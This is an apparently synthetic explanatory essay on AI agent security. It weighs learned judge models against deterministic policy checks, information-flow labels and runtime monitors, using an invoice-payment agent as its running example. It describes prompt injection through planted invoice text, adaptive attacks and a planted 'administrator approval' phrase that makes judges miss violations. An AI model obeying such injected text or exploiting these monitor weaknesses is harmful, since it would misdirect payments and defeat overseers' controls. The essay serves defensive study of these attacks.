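# When learned components add safety value over deterministic code in security-critical AI pipelines

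## What the learned and the coded parts of a pipeline do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases, code repositories and bank accounts, usually with some checks between the model and those systems. Many of these checks are ordinary code, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients. Others are models that read a proposed action and approve or block it. Anyone who builds such a pipeline for work where a mistake could lose money or leak secrets has to decide how much of the protection should rest on *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training, and how much on rules in code.

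Practitioners disagree about how far to rely on models for security. Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud provider AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that "the model is never the control" in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They want code to refuse every action by default. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* that coded rules miss context and models remain open to manipulation, so an agent needs both. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly due to the several possible meanings of "the learned part helps", which a small example can distinguish.

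### One invoice, from inbox to payment

Suppose an office agent can read incoming email and pay invoices. The office manager tells it to pay the print shop for the March brochures. The invoice, attached to an email, is for $340 and gives an account number. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment, includes a similar task, a request to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". The user names the action, but the payee and the amount come from a document that somebody else wrote.

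A language model, the *learned planner*, first searches the mailbox and opens the attachment. It then proposes a *tool call*, a structured request to pay $340 to a particular account, but no money has moved yet.

Code then intercepts the call. It looks up the print shop in the vendor database, compares the account number with the one on file, and compares the amount with a limit. Díaz and colleagues describe one such rule, which blocks purchases over $500 and asks the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. Where the code gets its facts also matters. In *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into coded gates, the agent's assertions never enter the store of facts, so a planted sentence such as "the user has approved this transfer" has no effect. In the payments agent described in *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026), code also runs a checksum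 on the card number and stores the number in a variable, so the model never has to retype it.

All of this depends on *complete mediation*, which means that every consequential action must pass through the check before it takes effect. If the agent can also use a browser that is logged in to the bank's website, the vendor list provides very little protection.

The payment may pass every rule and still be wrong, for instance if it settles the February invoice that the manager is disputing. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an attack study of Google's protocol for agent payments, points out that cryptographic signatures protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning that produced it. So a second model, the *learned judge*, compares the proposed payment with the manager's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working judge of this kind in the AI company's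 coding agent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose and the contents of files the agent has read, so that neither the agent's justifications nor an attacker's text can influence the verdict. But in the office, such a judge would never receive the invoice, so it could not tell whether the planner had copied the account number or made it up.

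The manager gets whatever is left over, such as a new vendor, a changed account or a case that the judge escalates.

Models can also do a third job, writing the rules, before any invoice arrives. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a model to draft access rules in Cedar, a policy language that security engineers can read. Code checks the draft for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model compares it with the original prose. An ordinary rule engine then enforces the rules, so a cleverly worded email can't override them.

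The consequences of a mistake differ by job. If the planner proposes a bad payment, a later step can still stop it. If the judge approves one and no human reviews the decision, the money is gone. A mistake by the rule-writer applies to every invoice until somebody notices it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that enforcement will permit any unsafe action that the policy permits. The harmful actions that a written policy allows make up its *specification gap*. If the accountant never thought to forbid paying the same invoice twice, the second payment goes through even though every check works as designed.

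### "Deterministic" is a loose word

Engineers usually call the coded checks deterministic and contrast them with model judgment. AWS, for example, describes deterministic safeguards as those that "produce the same result every time". Coded checks do this, but engineers can make a neural network do it too.

Models often give different outputs for the same input, even with deliberate randomness switched off. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab removed this dependence on batch size in September 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model, but lost about 61.5% of the throughput. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines that remove it with minimal overhead, for both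 training and using a model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) built a whole inference engine and proved that its outputs are reproducible bit for bit, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler. The outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

So the office could run its learned judge on Vosti and always get the same verdict on the same invoice, but that verdict might be wrong. Qin and colleagues say that their definition covers repeatability, not correctness. Repeatability also applies only to identical input, so it does not limit how much the verdict might change when the print shop rewords its cover note.

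A person can read the vendor rule and work out which payments it will let through, but can't do this with the judge. A tester can try the rule at $499 and $501. For some rules, a mathematician can also prove that a property holds for every possible input. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for three customer-service domains as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. They proved that the program allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy, whatever has happened before. The guarantee assumes that the facts given to the check are true and that every call goes through it, and it is only as good as the policy that people reviewed.

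A *deterministic check* is a test written as readable rules in code that gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same inputs. Most of its advantage over a model comes from being readable, so a rule set that nobody has understood for years has lost much of that advantage, even though its verdicts are still consistent.

### Counting mistakes

*A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework, describes how an attacker could hide an instruction inside a normal-looking invoice to make the assistant swap the vendor's bank account for the attacker's. This is *prompt injection*, which means redirecting a model by hiding instructions in the data it reads. It works because language models take in everything as text and, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

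Suppose testers send the office 200 such invoices. The planner proposes the harmful payment for 40 of them. The checks block 28 of these payments, and the other 12 reach the attacker. The *attack success rate* of the whole pipeline is 12 out of 200, or 6%. The *false-negative rate* of the checks is the share of harmful payments reaching them that they let through, which is 12 out of 40, or 30%. If the checks also block 5 of 500 legitimate payments, their *false-positive rate* is 1%. *Utility* is the share of legitimate requests that the whole pipeline completes, so a failure in any part can lower it.

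A check can therefore be useless even when the attack success rate is low. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on several models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so every defence looked excellent. The choice of attack also matters. PIGuard, a trained filter for injected text, held the standard attack's success rate to 0.0% on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When Ma and colleagues let another model rewrite the attacks after seeing which ones worked, the rate rose to 28.0%.

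Lowering the rate of either false positives or false negatives usually raises the other. The judge that Anthropic describes has a fast first stage, which blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. With both running, false positives fall to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%. The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses, the judge identified the danger correctly but mistook something the user had said for consent, much like treating "sort out the print shop" as permission to pay whatever the print shop asks.

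### Three benefits that come apart

A new component could help the office make fewer harmful payments, pay more invoices, or interrupt the manager less often. These benefits are easy to confuse, and many components improve one while making another worse.

In the extreme case, a rule that blocks every payment stops all fraud but makes the agent useless to the office. Sankar and colleagues tested something close to this by letting an agent read records but not change them. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In their customer-service tests, where the policies allowed the changes that the job required, the same engine reduced completion only from 72.7% to 70.9%, as long as the agent was told which rule it had broken. This suggests that most of the loss in the first test came from what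 the policy allowed, not from the engine.

Learned filters can reduce task completion just as much. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and a similar filter, ProtectAI, cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model they tried, because the filters removed harmless text that the agent needed. Invoices are difficult for such filters because "please pay the following account" is both an instruction and the information the agent needs.

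A better planner mainly completes more tasks, but it can also do more harm. In the unguarded runs by Sankar and colleagues, moving from a very small model to one about eleven times larger raised task completion from 20.2% to 67.4%. Direct attack success also rose, from 46.7% to 74.4%, because a model that can follow the manager's instructions can also follow the attacker's. The two rates don't always rise together, though. A still larger model from a later release completed more tasks and had a lower attack success rate, 40.3%.

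Handing permission prompts to a judge saves users work whether or not it prevents damage. Its effect on safety depends on how carefully users were reading the prompts, so a judge with the same error rates could help inattentive users and make careful ones less safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the judge stopped 89%. Careful users would probably stop more than 13.6% when working on their own code, because the testers were working on someone else's and had little to lose. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. In an earlier account, it concedes that the judge is "arguably a regression" for someone who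 checks every action by hand.

### Added to the checks, or instead of them

Suppose the office already has its vendor list and its limit, and somebody proposes buying a learned judge. The office can ask whether adding the judge to the existing checks reduces expected harm when everything else stays fixed. That change in expected harm is the judge's *marginal contribution*. A harder question is whether the judge does better than its *strongest deterministic substitute*, the best code a competent team could write for the same job.

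The answers can easily differ. If the office's code checks the vendor's name but not the account number, a judge that catches nine out of ten swapped accounts contributes a lot. If a programmer then adds one line that compares the account number with the one on file, that line catches all ten. The judge now adds nothing against that kind of fraud, and it still delays an occasional legitimate invoice.

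*ClawSafety* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, reports a case in which a learned component provided real protection. An email from the treasurer, the most trusted sender, asked the agent to change some settings. The agent compared the new values with five other files, found that the five agreed with each other and disagreed with the email, and flagged a likely case of business email compromise, the fraud in which a criminal writes in a trusted colleague's name. The model picked a useful comparison before any programmer had written one. Code can make this kind of comparison well once somebody has thought of it. A later version of the attack got through when all five sources agreed on the fraudulent value, and code reading the same files would have failed in the same way.

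A learned component has to be compared with a strong deterministic rule, because a weak one makes the model look more useful than it is. *AgentBoundary* (2026) presents a $50,000 invoice in four versions. One harmless version is full of words like "fabricated" and "manipulated" but stays inside a quarantined test area. One fraudulent version uses bland language about audit and review while asking the agent to alter a real financial record. A rule that searches for alarming words misclassifies both, whereas a model that works out the effect of the request could classify them correctly. A rule that checks whether the agent is about to write to the test area or the live ledger would also separate these two.

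Some requests are hard to handle with code. A vendor list can't be used to interpret "Pay the caterer for Thursday, but hold the deposit until we've talked." Díaz and colleagues give a similar case, where sending an email after reading a document may deliver the summary the user asked for or steal the document. Programmers can sometimes avoid the question of meaning by tracking where data came from (information-flow control), and can require confirmation for any account number that arrived by email. That stops payment to a swapped account but doesn't help the system hold the deposit as the user asked.

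Experiments more often show what a model adds to existing code than whether better code could have replaced the model. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) studied an agent that hunts for security flaws, and separated a model that reviews the agent's findings from the coded rules that act on the reviews. The reviewing model accounted for the removal of false findings, and the rules alone removed none. This is decent evidence that the model added something to those rules. But Moutesidis designed the rules to enforce and record verdicts, and did not try to write code that could spot a false finding by itself.

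## Theory: what deterministic checks can and cannot decide

If the written policy forbids a harm, every consequential action passes through the deterministic check, and the check works from true facts, then no planner can cause that harm, no matter how thoroughly an attacker has manipulated it. A learned judge added behind the check would be redundant, as the earlier one was once a line of code compared the account numbers. This is an argument for leaving the learned judge out of the pipeline altogether.

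The argument is valid. Most of the disagreement is really about how often its premises hold.

### The replacement argument as a theorem

LeanGuard, the policy engine that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, gives the argument an exact form. Before a tool call runs, the engine assembles a context *c*, which consists of the call and its arguments, evidence from the company's own records, and the history of earlier events. It then applies three kinds of rules. A permit marks the call as belonging to an allowed class, a requirement adds a condition that has to hold, and a forbid rules the call out. The decision *D* is:

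*D*(*c*) = allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (every rule evaluated without error)

Here ⇔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". In the office, a permit might cover paying invoices, and the requirements might be that the account matches the one on file and the manager has confirmed the payment. The condition about errors matters when data is missing. If the vendor database is down, a program that only looks for a mismatch won't find one and will pay the invoice. LeanGuard treats the missing data as an error and refuses.

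The proof mentioned earlier shows that whenever *D* returns "allow", the context satisfies the formal meaning of the policy, which Sankar and colleagues defined separately from the program that enforces it. The theorem covers every policy and context and assumes nothing about the planner. A hijacked planner can choose which calls to propose, but as long as the evidence is true and every call goes through the engine, it can't make any change the policy denies.

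A judge that can only block leaves this guarantee intact, because an action then has to satisfy both the rules and the judge. The guarantee is lost if the judge can also overrule a refusal. If the office lets a model approve blocked payments that it classifies as false alarms, the forbidden payment becomes possible again whenever the model is wrong.

### Testing the premises on the invoice

The office's real policy is "don't pay fraudulent invoices", which code can't apply directly, so the accountant has to translate it into conditions such as "the account is on file" and "nobody has paid this invoice number before". Each condition covers part of the fraud, and the rest falls into the specification gap. A proof about the engine doesn't close that gap. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of each written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. They drafted the rules with a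 model's help, corrected them by hand, and state that the proofs don't catch errors made at that stage.

Software can find some of the holes in a policy. *Tether* (2026), which describes another policy engine for agents, uses a benchmark policy of 24 rules plus numerous allowlists and exemptions, and warns that policies of this size are easy to get wrong. It lets the user name a starting state and a bad state. A language model then tries either to prove that no sequence of permitted actions leads from the first to the second, or to find one that does. If the office names "two payments for one invoice" as a bad state and no rule prevents it, the search should find the sequence of paying the invoice and then paying it again. However, someone still has to think of naming double payment as a bad state.

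Some rule languages are also too expressive to analyze fully. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that if rules can increment, decrement and test two counters for zero, no algorithm can determine for every rule set whether it will ever block anything. An algorithm can determine this for a restricted language the paper describes, in which counters only go up and each guard compares a counter with a fixed number. That language can still express daily spending caps per recipient, quotas, and "send nothing after the user revokes access". An office that wants to check its own policy has a good reason to keep the rules this simple.

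Complete mediation is hard to achieve because the check has to recognise every route to the harm. A rule that limits payments needs a definition of "payment" that includes refunds, gift cards and changes to a standing order. Some routes don't involve a tool call. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, and Sankar and colleagues report that attacks whose harm lies in the agent's reply, such as a misreported bill amount, could still succeed. In the office, a hijacked agent could write to the manager, "The print shop has changed banks, please update its account." If the manager does so, the next payment will pass every rule.

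The facts that a check relies on can also be wrong. In that payment, the check compares the account with the vendor database, which is only as reliable as the procedure for changing it. More sophisticated rules can make this problem worse. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studies rules that use timing and relations between events, and finds that they can distinguish more cases but depend on content that an attacker can write into. For example, an attacker posing as the vendor could satisfy the rule "Pay only accounts that the vendor has mentioned in an earlier email" by first sending an email that mentions the attacker's account.

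Consent is an especially difficult fact to supply to a deterministic check. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action, including its arguments and the state of the records at the time, and accepts it only once. It also reserves a single-use operation before the tool runs, so a payment that times out at the bank doesn't go out twice. But the proof doesn't cover the step that turns the manager's "yes, fine, as long as it's under 400" into a confirmation record. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service experiments, a separate model call performed this step, and their audit found errors such as an approval that had lost the user's payment limit. The theorem still held in those cases, but the learned component had supplied a false fact.

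Judge models also need accurate facts, and they often have fewer than deterministic checks do. In the same experiments, a judge model objected when LeanGuard let agents switch on roaming for customers' phones. The judge did not have LeanGuard's record that the phones were abroad.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Deterministic checks cannot enforce some policies, even with perfect facts and complete mediation. In the classic paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program step by step and stops it just before a violation. Firewalls, operating-system access controls and most checks on agents' tool calls work this way.

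Schneider calls one complete sequence of steps an execution, or a run. The monitor has access only to the current run, so the policy must be a condition that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. The monitor has no access to future steps, so it can't allow a bad beginning on the chance that a later step will repair it. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Policies that fit within these limits are *safety properties*, a technical term for rules requiring that some definite bad thing never happen. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

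"Never pay an account that isn't on file" is a safety property because a violation happens at an identifiable step. "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid" isn't one, because the agent could still pay later, however long it has delayed. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

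Even some safety properties can't be enforced by stopping the program. "No user waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource" is violated at a definite moment, but stopping the program doesn't prevent the violation because time keeps passing. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's setting by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

A monitor in Schneider's sense can remember everything that has happened so far in a run, but many practical checks don't use that history. A $500 limit on each payment, for example, allows two payments of $300. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a similar case with a calendar agent whose disclosures were all individually allowed but could add up to more than the user had agreed to share. The combined disclosures exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each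 action with the agent's purpose left 20 such runs. A guard written in ordinary code that kept a running total left none, and it didn't block any of the 120 harmless control runs.

Monitors can also enforce more policies by editing a run instead of stopping it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that hold back a program's actions and release them later. Suppose every payment must be followed by a ledger entry. The run violates this policy after the payment but satisfies it again after the entry, so the policy isn't a safety property. An editing monitor enforces it by simulating the payment, waiting for the ledger entry, and then carrying out both, much as databases handle transactions.

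The trick fails when the outside world has to respond. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. Ray applies this to agents with the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Once an irreversible payment has gone out, the check can't recall it if no confirmation comes. If the check blocks the payment to be safe, it also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have come. The office can recover some of the lost enforcement power by queuing the agent's payments and sending them to the bank in the evening, as long as nothing the agent does before then depends on the bank's answer.

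A learned judge could predict whether the confirmation will arrive, perhaps accurately enough to be useful. Because it would sometimes be wrong, the office would get a lower rate of unconfirmed payments but no guarantee that every payment is confirmed.

A deterministic check that sees only one run cannot enforce a policy that depends on what would have happened in a different run. Pandey and colleagues consider a scheduling assistant that may reveal which slots are free but not why the others are busy. Suppose it offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when the same busy slot is a confidential interview. Both offered slots are free, so each message is acceptable on its own. Only comparing the two runs shows that the assistant's offer depends on the reason it was supposed to keep private.

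The policy requires any two runs with the same request and the same free slots to disclose the same thing. A single run always agrees with itself, so each run taken alone complies. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its verdict, so it applies to a large language model as well as to a list of forbidden words.

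Pandey and colleagues also tested this with nine language models as judges. When the models judged each step alone, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each. The ninth blocked a step in 3 trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless comparison case. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17. The improvement came from the extra information, which a program without a language model could also use. Better still, the office could give the assistant a calendar that shows only free and busy slots, so the confidential reason never reaches it.

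### Tracking where data came from

Information flow, or what may influence what, was Schneider's main example of a policy that no such monitor can enforce exactly. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the policy, but it will also block some harmless actions. *Information-flow control* for agents enforces such a rule using labels, and it is the most developed way to stop prompt injection with code. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism.

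Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be "public" or "secret", or it can list the people who may read the data. In the office, the manager's request is trusted, and an emailed invoice is untrusted.

When the system derives new data from several inputs, the result takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. It is untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people on every input's reader list may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read the budget, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The same rule applies to a language model's output. Once the planner has read an untrusted email, everything it proposes afterwards is untrusted, whether or not the email influenced it.

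Code checks the labels before each tool call, using two main policies. The *trusted action* policy allows a call only if the decision to make it, and every argument that the policy marks as sensitive, came from trusted data. The *permitted flow* policy allows data to leave only if all the recipients may read it. Consequential actions such as payments must satisfy the first policy, while tools that send data out can satisfy either. The agent can therefore send the budget to an outside accountant at the manager's request, but not because of an instruction hidden in an invoice.

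On its own, this would make the office agent nearly useless, because it couldn't pay anything after reading the invoice. The system solves this by hiding untrusted data from the planner. It stores the invoice in a *variable*, a named container, and gives the planner only the name. A second model, working in isolation, can extract the amount and put it in another variable. The planner then proposes paying the amount in that variable to the account listed in the vendor database.

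Whether this call goes through depends on which arguments the office requires to be trusted. If only the account must be trusted, the payment goes through, because the account came from the company's database. Text planted in the invoice can't redirect the money, because the planner never reads it. The planted text could still inflate the amount, so the office also needs a limit on the amount. If the amount must be trusted too, the payment waits for the manager's approval.

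Some tasks require the planner to read the untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a legitimate email with a ten-item to-do list. Reading it would make the planner's context untrusted, so the user would have to approve each of the ten actions. Their agent can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which relabels it as trusted and lets the ten actions proceed. This replaces ten approvals with one, but the protection then depends on how carefully the user read the email.

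The guarantee assumes that the planner's model, the user and the software behind the tools are all trustworthy. The labels record where data came from, not whether anyone used it sensibly. If the planner confuses the March brochures with the disputed February invoice, every sensitive argument can be labeled trusted and the payment still goes to the right vendor for the wrong job. A dishonest manager's request would also pass the label checks. Information-flow control can therefore make a judge redundant against injected instructions, but something else has to catch the planner's own mistakes.

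It also leaves the scheduling leak open. Pandey and colleagues examined the published designs of six agent safeguards, including CaMeL and Fides, two systems that track labels or permissions in this way. None of the six compares runs, so none covers that leak. They didn't test the software, but their proof implies that testing it could not have improved this result unless the software compared runs or accepted false alarms.

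### When a good and a bad command are identical

A popular argument for learned judges is that some dangerous actions look identical to safe ones. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) divides dangerous actions into two types. Some contain a recognisable signature, such as a command that deletes an entire disk, and coded rules handle these well. Others look like ordinary work and are dangerous only because of their purpose or destination. Yang's clearest example is "kubectl get secret", a command that retrieves a stored credential, such as a password, from the system that runs a company's applications. An engineer fixing a broken application and a thief collecting passwords may type exactly the same command. Yang concludes that rules can't distinguish between such cases and that a judge that understands intent is needed.

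Neither rules nor a learned judge can separate the thefts from the repairs if they receive only the command. Any procedure, learned or coded, gives identical inputs the same verdict, or the same chance of each verdict if it involves randomness. If it blocks the command with probability *p*, it blocks a share *p* of both the thefts and the repairs. Its false-negative rate is 1 − *p* and its false-positive rate is *p*, so the two always add up to 100%, as they would with a weighted coin flip. Yang writes that "no function of that string can separate them", and a language model reading the string is such a function.

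Ray proves more generally that the available information sets a lowest achievable false-positive rate at each false-negative rate, and that no rule, model or combination of models using the same information can do better. Only additional information can lower that limit, and it does not always do so.

Ray also measured how much it helps a judge to know where an instruction came from. In 123 pairs built from AgentDojo tasks, the tool call and the instruction were identical to the byte, but in one case the instruction came from the user and in the other from a tool's output. Without the source, any judge would score 50%. With it, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised case as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, a model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%. The two cases in each pair differed only in the label "user" or "tool output", so a line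 of code that receives the label would get every pair right.

Most of Yang's other twins aren't identical. Of the five pairs in the table, Yang describes only the kubectl pair as byte-identical. In another, the harmless action reads a hundred rows from a database, while the harmful one copies the whole user table and passes it to a program that sends it elsewhere. A third contrasts a well-known software package with a malicious one that has a similar name. Code can read the query and compare the package name with an approved list.

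Yang replies that attackers can phrase a harmful query in many ways, so banning one phrase achieves little. That is a good objection to rules about phrases, and Yang had this problem when trying to write more rules, but it applies less to rules about effects. If the agent's database account isn't allowed to run outside programs, this version of the attack fails however the attacker words it. Yang's failed attempt to write better rules also doesn't establish that no better ones exist.

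In one of the harder pairs, the harmless action uploads a finished piece of software to an approved storage service, and the harmful one uploads stolen secrets to the same service. A rule about the destination allows both unless it also restricts the folder. Code can search the file for known password formats, but it will probably miss a customer list rewritten as meeting notes, which a language model might recognise. The file contains enough information to decide, so in principle some program could make the same judgment, but nobody knows how to write that program as readable rules.

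A judge can therefore outperform the available code by receiving context that the code doesn't, or by using the same data to compute something that nobody has managed to write as a rule. Judging the kubectl command may require both. Suppose the manager has asked the agent to find out why the website is down. Reading the website's database password fits that request, but reading the payroll system's password doesn't. Code can decide this if the request arrives as a form that names the broken service and the company keeps a list of which password belongs to which service. If the request is "customers say checkout is acting up again, can you look?", something has to connect "checkout" to a particular service, and a model is much better at that than any rule the office is likely to write.

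### What is left for a learned judge

A judge can help with the specification gap, meaning the cases the policy leaves out. The disputed February invoice passes every rule because no rule covers disputes, but a judge that receives the manager's correspondence could notice the problem. The more the policy leaves out, the more harm a judge can prevent. The gap can shrink, since after the first such case the accountant can add a "disputed" field to the ledger and a rule that checks it. A judge is worth more where the exceptions keep changing or exist only in conversation, as with a deposit that the manager wants to hold "until we've talked".

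The other place a learned component can help is inside the check, where it supplies facts that code can't obtain. Ray gives the example of an assistant with three policies: it must not transfer more than a fixed amount to anyone in a day, send anything after the user revokes access, or email personal data to unapproved recipients. Code can check the transfers and the revocation exactly. The third policy depends on whether a message contains personal data, which Ray treats as a question for a fallible judge. The coded check can use the judge's output for that one question and apply the rule itself, so it enforces the third policy as reliably as the judge identifies personal data. An error by the judge can let a prohibited message through, but it can't raise the transfer limit.

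In both places, the judge must read material that an attacker may have written. Ray added a short phrase about an administrator's prior approval to the text that judges received, without changing the request itself. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. This is a reason to withhold file contents and the agent's own prose from the judge, as Anthropic does, even though doing so also deprives the judge of useful facts.

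An attacker who can retry has a further advantage. If a judge misses a share β of harmful actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *H* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. With a 5% miss rate, that chance is 64% after 20 attempts. A coded rule that locks the agent after three harmful proposals would reduce it to about 14%.

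## Theory: how learned and coded parts fail together

Suppose the office keeps its coded rules and adds a judge behind them. Tests show that the code misses 20% of harmful payments and the judge misses 15%. How many harmful payments get through depends on these rates, but also on which decision stands when the code and the judge disagree, and on how often both miss the same payment.

### Who has the last word

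The office could let either part block a payment. It could let the judge overrule the code's refusals, which would allow some legitimate payments that the code blocked. Or it could let the judge only escalate payments that the code allows, leaving the decision to the manager. The table assumes that the manager stops half of the harmful payments that the judge escalates, the code wrongly blocks 1% of harmless payments, and the judge wrongly objects to 4%.

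| Rule | Harmful payments that go out if the misses are independent | Harmful payments that go out if the code shares every miss of the judge | Harmless payments blocked if the errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part may block | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| Judge may overrule a refusal | 32% | 20% | 0.04% |
| Judge may only escalate | 11.5% | 17.5% | 1%, and the manager reviews another 4% |

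When either part may block, a harmful payment gets through only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(code misses) × P(judge misses, given that the code missed)

If the judge does as well on the harmful payments that the code missed as on the others, the misses are independent, and both miss 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of harmful payments. If the code also misses every payment that the judge misses, both miss 15%. Of 100 harmful payments, the code misses 20, and the judge catches only 5 of those. The office could then remove the code without changing the miss rate.

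False blocks add up under this rule, because a harmless payment has to satisfy both parts. They can also do damage. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The plane was stalling and actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

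Letting the judge overrule refusals nearly eliminates false blocks, but it lets more harmful payments through. The code misses 20% of harmful payments, and the judge wrongly releases 15% of the rest, so 32% get through in total. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar design in an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A simple device monitored low fuel independently, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both of the more sophisticated fuel computers had failed, probably because the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

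A judge that can only escalate payments to a manager can't release a forbidden one, but its value depends on how carefully the manager reviews them. If the manager were no more careful than Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, 17.7% of harmful payments would still go out, even if misses were independent. Without a judge, 20% would go out.

### Why separate parts miss the same cases

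Engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, 23 of the 27 programs gave correct results on more than 99.9% of a million further tests. But on 1,255 of those tests, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

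Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so being at different universities didn't prevent students from making the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one small application, and that voting may still help, though less than independence predicts.

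Parts can fail together even without making the same mistake, because some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose a quarter of the harmful payments are subtle, such as invoices from a real vendor for work that nobody did. The code misses 80% of these, the judge misses 60%, and neither misses anything else. The overall miss rates are still 20% and 15%. Within the subtle group the misses are independent, yet the pair misses 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 12% of all harmful payments, four times what multiplying the overall rates would suggest. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula:

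P(both miss) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the overall miss rates, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the chances that each part misses a particular kind of case. The covariance measures how much the two parts tend to miss the same kinds of case. In the example, it adds 9 percentage points to the 3% joint miss rate expected under independence.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 programs, written with 23 models in three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two of these 48 programs to fail; if their failures were independent, the expected number was 115. Many programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

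Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement probably came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of individual failures. The worst groups failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of a group's programs share.

Learned judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two answers was better. They estimated that a panel of *n* judges is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For ten judges built from five small models, *ρ* was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the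 time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

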